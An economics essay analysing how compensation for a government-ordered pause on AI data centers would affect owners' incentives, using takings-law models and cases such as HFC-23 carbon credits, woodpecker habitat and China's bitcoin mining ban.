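Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, found that when the government's decision to take land doesn't depend on how the owner has used it, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is not. Full compensation creates moral hazard because the owner keeps the profit if the land isn't taken and passes the loss to the state if it is.

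Suppose a data center costs 100 to build and will yield 120 if no pause comes and nothing if one does. The chance of a pause is 30%. The expected yield is 0.7 × 120 = 84, which is 16 less than the cost, so an owner without compensation would not build it. If the state promises to pay 120 in a pause, the owner receives 120 either way and builds because a profit of 20 is certain. The state can expect to pay 0.3 × 120 = 36, of which 20 is the owner's profit and 16 covers the expected loss on the site.

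If the state instead refunds a share s of the construction cost, the owner can expect to receive 84 + 0.3 × 100 × s, so building is profitable once s exceeds about 53%. This threshold rises with the chance of a pause, from 20% when the chance is 20% to 80% when it is 50%. A government therefore can't choose a safe share without knowing how likely companies think a pause is.

Compensation also affects how much an owner spends on a site. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, a survey of this literature, present a general version of the model. An owner who spends x has a property worth V(x), and each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. If p is the chance of a taking, the efficient amount to spend satisfies:

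(1 − p) × V′(x) = 1

V′(x) is the value that the last dollar adds. An owner who would receive compensation of C(x) spends until:

p × C′(x) + (1 − p) × V′(x) = 1

These conditions agree if C′(x) is zero, meaning that the owner can't increase the compensation by spending more. Suppose V(x) is 20 times the square root of x and p is again 30%. The efficient amount to spend is 49, but an owner promised full compensation spends 100.

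C′(x) is zero if the state pays nothing, and also if it pays any fixed sum. In the first example, suppose the state promises to pay the company 50 in a pause whether or not it builds the site. This promise is worth 15 on average. Building would lower the company's expected result from 15 to −1, the same loss of 16 as without the promise, so the company doesn't build. Paying an owner the book value from a date before the government announced its plans works the same way, because nothing the owner buys later can change that value.

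A levy can also remove the distortion. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* shows that the effects of compensation and property taxes on investment cancel out if the taxes pay for the compensation. An owner who would receive 120 in a pause would pay 36 beforehand, so building the site would again lose 16. General taxation would not have this effect, because most of the money would come from people who own no data centers.

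All of this assumes that companies take the chance of a pause seriously. A company that thinks a pause is impossible will build with or without a promise of compensation. The waste is smaller if the order is short. If a pause reduced the example site's yield to 90 instead of nothing, its expected yield would be 111, and it would be worth building anyway.

### Kaplow's case against relief

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow applied similar reasoning to almost every kind of legal change. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about government action is much like any other business risk, and that the market usually handles it more efficiently than government relief does. He restated the argument more cautiously in *Transition Policy* (2003).

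Kaplow compares changes in the law to floods. People who build near a river can buy insurance, which costs more for a larger building. If the government covers flood losses, they ignore part of the risk and build too much. Similarly, manufacturers who expect compensation when the government bans a harmful product will invest too much in products that may turn out to be harmful. The argument fits AI well because the companies doing the most dangerous work may be the most likely to trigger an order.

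Insurance can avoid this problem if the payment depends on the event instead of the damage. Kaplow's example is a flood policy that pays according to how high the water rises, so the owner still benefits from every loss the owner prevents. A compute contract could similarly pay a fixed sum for each month of a pause, whatever machines the owner had installed by then.

Kaplow points out that large companies with many shareholders don't need much protection from risk. This applies more to Amazon or Microsoft than to a small firm that has borrowed to buy its chips. Such a firm would probably struggle to buy insurance, because private cover against takings is generally unavailable, according to Miceli and Segerson.

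*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* argues that it can be better to exempt past investments from a new rule, because adjusting to the rule costs money and the public gains only the improvement over what people did to comply with the old one. But Kaplow notes that exempt producers go on causing harm, while compensated ones stop. If a government wants to soften an order against dangerous data centers, it would do better to pay the owners than to let the data centers keep running.

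### How payment affects the government

Compensation also influences the officials who decide whether to order a pause. Economists say a government has "fiscal illusion" when it counts only the costs in its own budget. Suppose a pause would cost owners 120 and prevent harm worth 50. A government that pays no compensation might order it anyway, because the 120 does not come out of its budget. If it had to pay the owners 120, it would not order the pause.

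Kaplow objects that the benefits usually don't appear in the budget either. A finance minister would see a bill of up to $429 billion for idling America's data centers, but no income from a disaster that didn't happen. A duty to pay could therefore make the government act too late. The problem is worse if much of the benefit goes to foreigners. If a pause costs owners 120 and prevents harm worth 300, the world gains 180. But if only 100 of that harm would have occurred at home, a government that has to pay the owners 120 will refuse.

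Paying owners could also make an order easier to pass by reducing their opposition. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, who found that federal highway money tended to shift towards American states that required less compensation. This suggests that a duty to pay discourages government action, at least for roads.

Owners may also try to influence the government's decision. Blume and colleagues found that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient if owners' investments affect what the government does. Miceli and Segerson explain that an owner who expects too little compensation may over-invest to make the property too valuable to take. An AI company could do this by running hospital software on the same machines as its riskiest models.

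Miceli and Segerson show that the state could solve these problems by paying a fixed sum equal to the full value the property would have if the owner had spent the efficient amount on it. In the example where the efficient amount is 49, the state would pay 140, whatever the owner had spent. Officials would have to work out how large an efficient data center would be, which is hard when estimates of a gigawatt's yearly revenue range from $12 billion to more than $100 billion.

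They had proposed a cheaper rule in an earlier article, also called *Regulatory Takings* (1994). The state pays only if its order was not worth the cost:

Payment = V(x) if B < V(x*), and 0 if B ≥ V(x*)

B is the benefit of the order, measured as the harm it prevents, and V(x*) is the value of a property with the efficient investment. If V(x*) is 140, the state has to pay for an order that prevents harm worth 100 but not for one that prevents harm worth 200. A government that wants to avoid paying will then give only worthwhile orders. Owners expect no compensation for those, so they have no reason to overbuild. If everyone behaves as the model predicts, the state never pays.

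Miceli and Segerson think this rule explains much of American takings law. For example, when the Supreme Court denied the Kansas brewer compensation in Mugler, it could be understood as deciding that the ban on beer was worth its cost.

The rule would be hard to apply to an AI pause, because a judge would have to estimate how much harm the pause had prevented. Kaplow adds that if anyone could reliably identify bad orders, it would be better to use that knowledge to avoid giving them, though the prospect of paying might encourage officials to use it. The rule also gives owners nothing when a pause is justified, so those with large debts could still go bankrupt.

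### Chemical plants that made more waste gas

Carbon credits gave some factories a reason to produce the pollution they were paid to destroy. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

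The scheme treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. By 2010, HFC-23 projects had received 52% of all credits issued, according to *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, a paper from the UN's climate body (UNFCCC). The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant.

Waste gas was normally between 1.4% and 4% of the refrigerant produced, but one plant averaged only 1.1% for five months. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year with 3% waste can earn 3.5 million credits for destroying the waste gas. If it cut the waste to 1.1%, it would lose 2.2 million of those credits.

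The UN had expected this problem and set two limits. A plant could earn credits only on output up to its highest annual level from 2000 to 2004, and only on waste up to a rate of 3% or its own lowest rate in those years, whichever was lower. Many plants appear to have adjusted to the limits. Twelve stopped production when they reached the output cap, and the waste rate at most plants settled close to 3%. *AM0001 Revision request* (2010), a complaint by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, reported lower waste rates when no credits were available.

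UNFCCC's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* found that the complaint was correct for the case it described but that some other plants had done the opposite. Plants might also have stopped at the cap for routine maintenance, and some destroyed gas without receiving credits for it. The panel concluded that the rules could overpay plants, but it could not tell which plants had been overpaid.

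The evidence from Russia is stronger. In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied factories there that had earned credits under a parallel scheme for industrialised countries. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that one plant's waste sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas, rose from 2% of its useful output to 16.9% after it could earn credits. Schneider estimated that Russian plants had received 28 to 33 million excess credits. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) gives the total earned by the four plants in the study as 54 million, so by Schneider's estimate more than half were excess.

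The extra gas did no direct harm because the plants destroyed it, but other countries bought the credits and used them to avoid cutting their own emissions. Russia could approve its own projects, and three of them removed their safeguards in 2011, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. A country that receives international money for idle data centers should therefore not be the only one to certify its claims.

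### Forests cut before the woodpeckers arrived

Landowners in North Carolina destroyed the habitat of an endangered bird because they expected restrictions without compensation. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Under the US Endangered Species Act, an owner may not damage the habitat of endangered birds living on the property, but may cut the trees before any arrive.

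Guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony of woodpeckers, which could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, examined more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990 to see whether owners cut early to avoid this cost. All of the plots were potentially suitable for the birds, but owners of plots closer to existing colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and to cut them younger. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more inclined to cut, and to clear everything at once.

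The effect seems to have faded later. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. In 1992, a draft government manual halved the required acreage, and a programme begun in 1995 promised owners no further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of birds. These changes may explain the difference, since both reduced what an owner could lose by keeping old trees.

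A government can start a rush to avoid regulation merely by collecting information. In 2006 the federal wildlife agency told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, a small North Carolina city, that it was mapping land to protect. Owners responded by cutting down mature pines, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). The city issued 368 timber-cutting permits within months, largely because owners feared regulation (The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*).

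If owners of AI chips saw a national register as the first step towards an unpaid shutdown, they might leave chips off it or send them abroad. The government could encourage registration by promising to compensate only the owners of registered chips.

### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

In 2021 China ordered bitcoin miners to switch off their computers, and no compensation scheme for them is known. China's mining capacity was 70.9 exahashes (billion billion calculations) per second in May 2021, 44% of the world total, and apparently zero in July (DSHR's Blog, *The Great Mining Migration*, 2021). Global capacity fell by 38% in June (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021).

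Much of the capacity soon appeared elsewhere. Between April and August, the United States' share of the world total rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. The published shares and capacities imply a world total of about 161 exahashes in May and 121 in August. Capacity outside China therefore seems to have grown by about 30 exahashes, or 43% of what China had lost.

In September, however, about 30 exahashes reappeared in China, and by January 2022 it had 21.1% of the world total (Forkast, 2022). Some of these machines had probably never stopped. *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (South China Morning Post, 2022) reports that miners seem to have used foreign internet connections to hide their location until they thought it was safe. Rauchs had already doubted the August figures for Ireland and Germany, which put 9% of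 the world's mining in the two countries despite little sign of activity there.

Four months after May, at least 43% of China's earlier capacity was running inside the country. The rest had moved abroad, stopped or stayed hidden, and the data can't show how much capacity fell into each group. China's share had been falling since 2019, when it was about 75%, so the ban did not cause all of the move abroad.

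AI chips would be harder to hide than mining machines, which can work separately in small groups. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them. But owners could still ship the chips abroad, and they would have more reason to do so if they received no compensation.

### Carelessness, rushed training and countries that build to be paid

An AI developer may be able to influence whether a pause happens. Suppose a developer owns a finished site worth 120 and can spend 5 on security that lowers the chance of a pause from 30% to 20%. Without compensation, the security saves the developer 12 on average, so it is worth buying. With full compensation, the developer loses nothing in a pause and is better off not spending the 5.

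Refusing compensation would not by itself make companies careful enough. If ten companies own similar sites, security at one reduces the risk to all ten. If that reduction is worth 12 to each company, security costing 20 would bring a total benefit of 120, but the company that had to pay for it would refuse, even if it expected no compensation. A developer whose negligence causes a pause should therefore also be liable for some of the other owners' losses.

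Companies might also rush to train models before a pause begins. Miceli and Segerson describe a similar choice for a landowner who can build now or wait and risk a ban. Suppose a model is worth 80 if a company trains it now and 100 if the company first spends a year testing its methods properly. A 30% chance that a pause will cancel the later training run reduces the expected value of waiting to 70, so the company starts now.

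The company would wait if the state promised to pay more than 33 for a cancelled run. But officials could not check the value of a model that doesn't exist, and companies could invent plans for expensive models. It would be easier to make rushing less profitable. The law could bar companies from using any model trained after the announcement until the pause ended. If the pause outlasted the model's commercial life, the rushed model would be worth only 0.7 × 80 = 56 on average, and the company would do better to wait.

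Governments might build data centers to collect money from an international fund. A threat to refuse payment may not stop them, and *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) explains why with a simple game about carbon credits. A company considers building a plant that would be profitable only with credits. The board that issues credits knows this and threatens to refuse them. Once the plant exists, the board must choose between paying the company to destroy its waste gas and letting the gas escape. The board prefers to pay. The company can foresee this, so it builds the plant.

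Unlike the board in Calel's game, which can't order the plant to close, a national government can order a new data center to shut down without paying, so its threat to refuse compensation is much easier to believe. An international fund dealing with a country outside the agreement would be in a weaker position, because it could only pay, persuade or ask its members to impose sanctions.

The temptation to build capacity just to collect compensation also depends on how much the fund pays. No country would spend $40 billion on a one-gigawatt site to receive $3.75 billion for its standing costs. But if the fund paid that amount for any gigawatt of computers, a government could profit by filling a building with obsolete chips for $3 billion. Paying by measured computing power instead of by the gigawatt would prevent this.

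### Which remedy works against which problem

The next table applies seven payment rules to the two examples, with a 30% chance of a pause. The middle column shows the owner's expected gain from building the new site, which wastes 16. The last column shows the gain from buying security for a finished site, which is worth doing.

| Payment in a pause | Gain from building | Gain from buying security |
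|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −16 | 7 |
| Full value (120) | 20 | −5 |
| Half the construction cost (50) | −1 | 2 |
| Full value up to a cap of 40 | −4 | 3 |
| Full value, but only for sites built before a cut-off date | −16 | −5 |
| Full value, but only for owners who bought the security | 15 | 31 |
| Full value, funded by a levy of 36 on each site | −16 | −5 |

A cut-off date prevents wasteful building because sites built after it get no compensation, but it doesn't make the owners of older sites more careful. The UN used a cut-off date for HFC-23 credits, refusing them to new refrigerant plants. It also counted any output above an old plant's historical maximum as new (UNFCCC 2005), so companies couldn't avoid the rule by expanding old plants.

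As a side effect, the UN's cut-off date gave owners a strong incentive to keep old plants running beyond their normal life. Owners of AI chips might similarly keep outdated machines plugged in to preserve their right to compensation. To avoid this, the government could let owners transfer an old chip's entitlement to its replacement, without increasing the amount.

A cut-off date works best if it comes without warning, as the ozone fund's did. Of the 19 HFC-23 plants, 14 had their highest output in the last year of the period used to set their caps. The UN panel thought some plants might have raised output to get a higher cap, although demand was growing anyway.

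Owners may also sell their sites after the announcement. If a site is worth 100 and has a 30% chance of becoming worthless, a buyer who expects no compensation will pay about 70. If the state then orders a pause and pays the buyer 100, the buyer receives a windfall of about 30. The state could limit compensation to what the buyer paid, but the seller would still have lost about 30. Miceli and Segerson discuss letting sellers claim such losses at the time of sale, and warn that a court would then have to estimate the chance of a future order.

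Partial payment reduces both problems but doesn't reliably solve either. The state could choose the right amount more easily if it paid standing costs instead of a share of the investment. If there is a 30% chance of an 18-month order, a promise to cover the one-gigawatt site's standing costs is worth about $1.1 billion, less than 3% of what the site cost to build. A promise to replace its lost profit is worth about $5 billion, or 12%. So covering standing costs would make few bad projects worth building and would still keep most owners out of bankruptcy.

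Caps limit the state's bill, but owners will probably claim everything up to the limit, as many chemical plants did. A cap per site would also encourage companies to split large sites into smaller ones, so the cap should apply to the whole corporate group.

Excluding owners who were at fault makes them more careful but doesn't stop overbuilding. In the table, a careful owner still gains 15 by building a site that should not exist. Miceli and Segerson discuss a related rule that compensates only owners who invested efficiently, but Kaplow considers efficiency very difficult to judge. A published list of security requirements would make the judgment easier, because officials would only have to check whether the owner had followed them.

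The exclusion should apply only to the company at fault, not to an innocent landlord or chip owner. An investigation could take months, so the state would have to pay everyone's standing costs at first and recover the money from a negligent company later. A company that might lose billions in compensation would have a reason to hide an accident. The state could reduce the payment by less if the company reported the accident promptly, and pay nothing if the company concealed it.

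Forfeiture is meant to deter owners from secretly restarting their machines. If the owner of the one-gigawatt site had to give up all past and future payments, it would lose $3.75 billion, about as much as it could earn by running the site secretly for four months. Monthly inspections would therefore make forfeiture a much stronger deterrent. Forfeiture would not deter owners who had built after the cut-off date or lost their compensation through negligence, because they would have nothing to forfeit. Inspectors should visit those sites most often, and the law would need separate fines for their owners.
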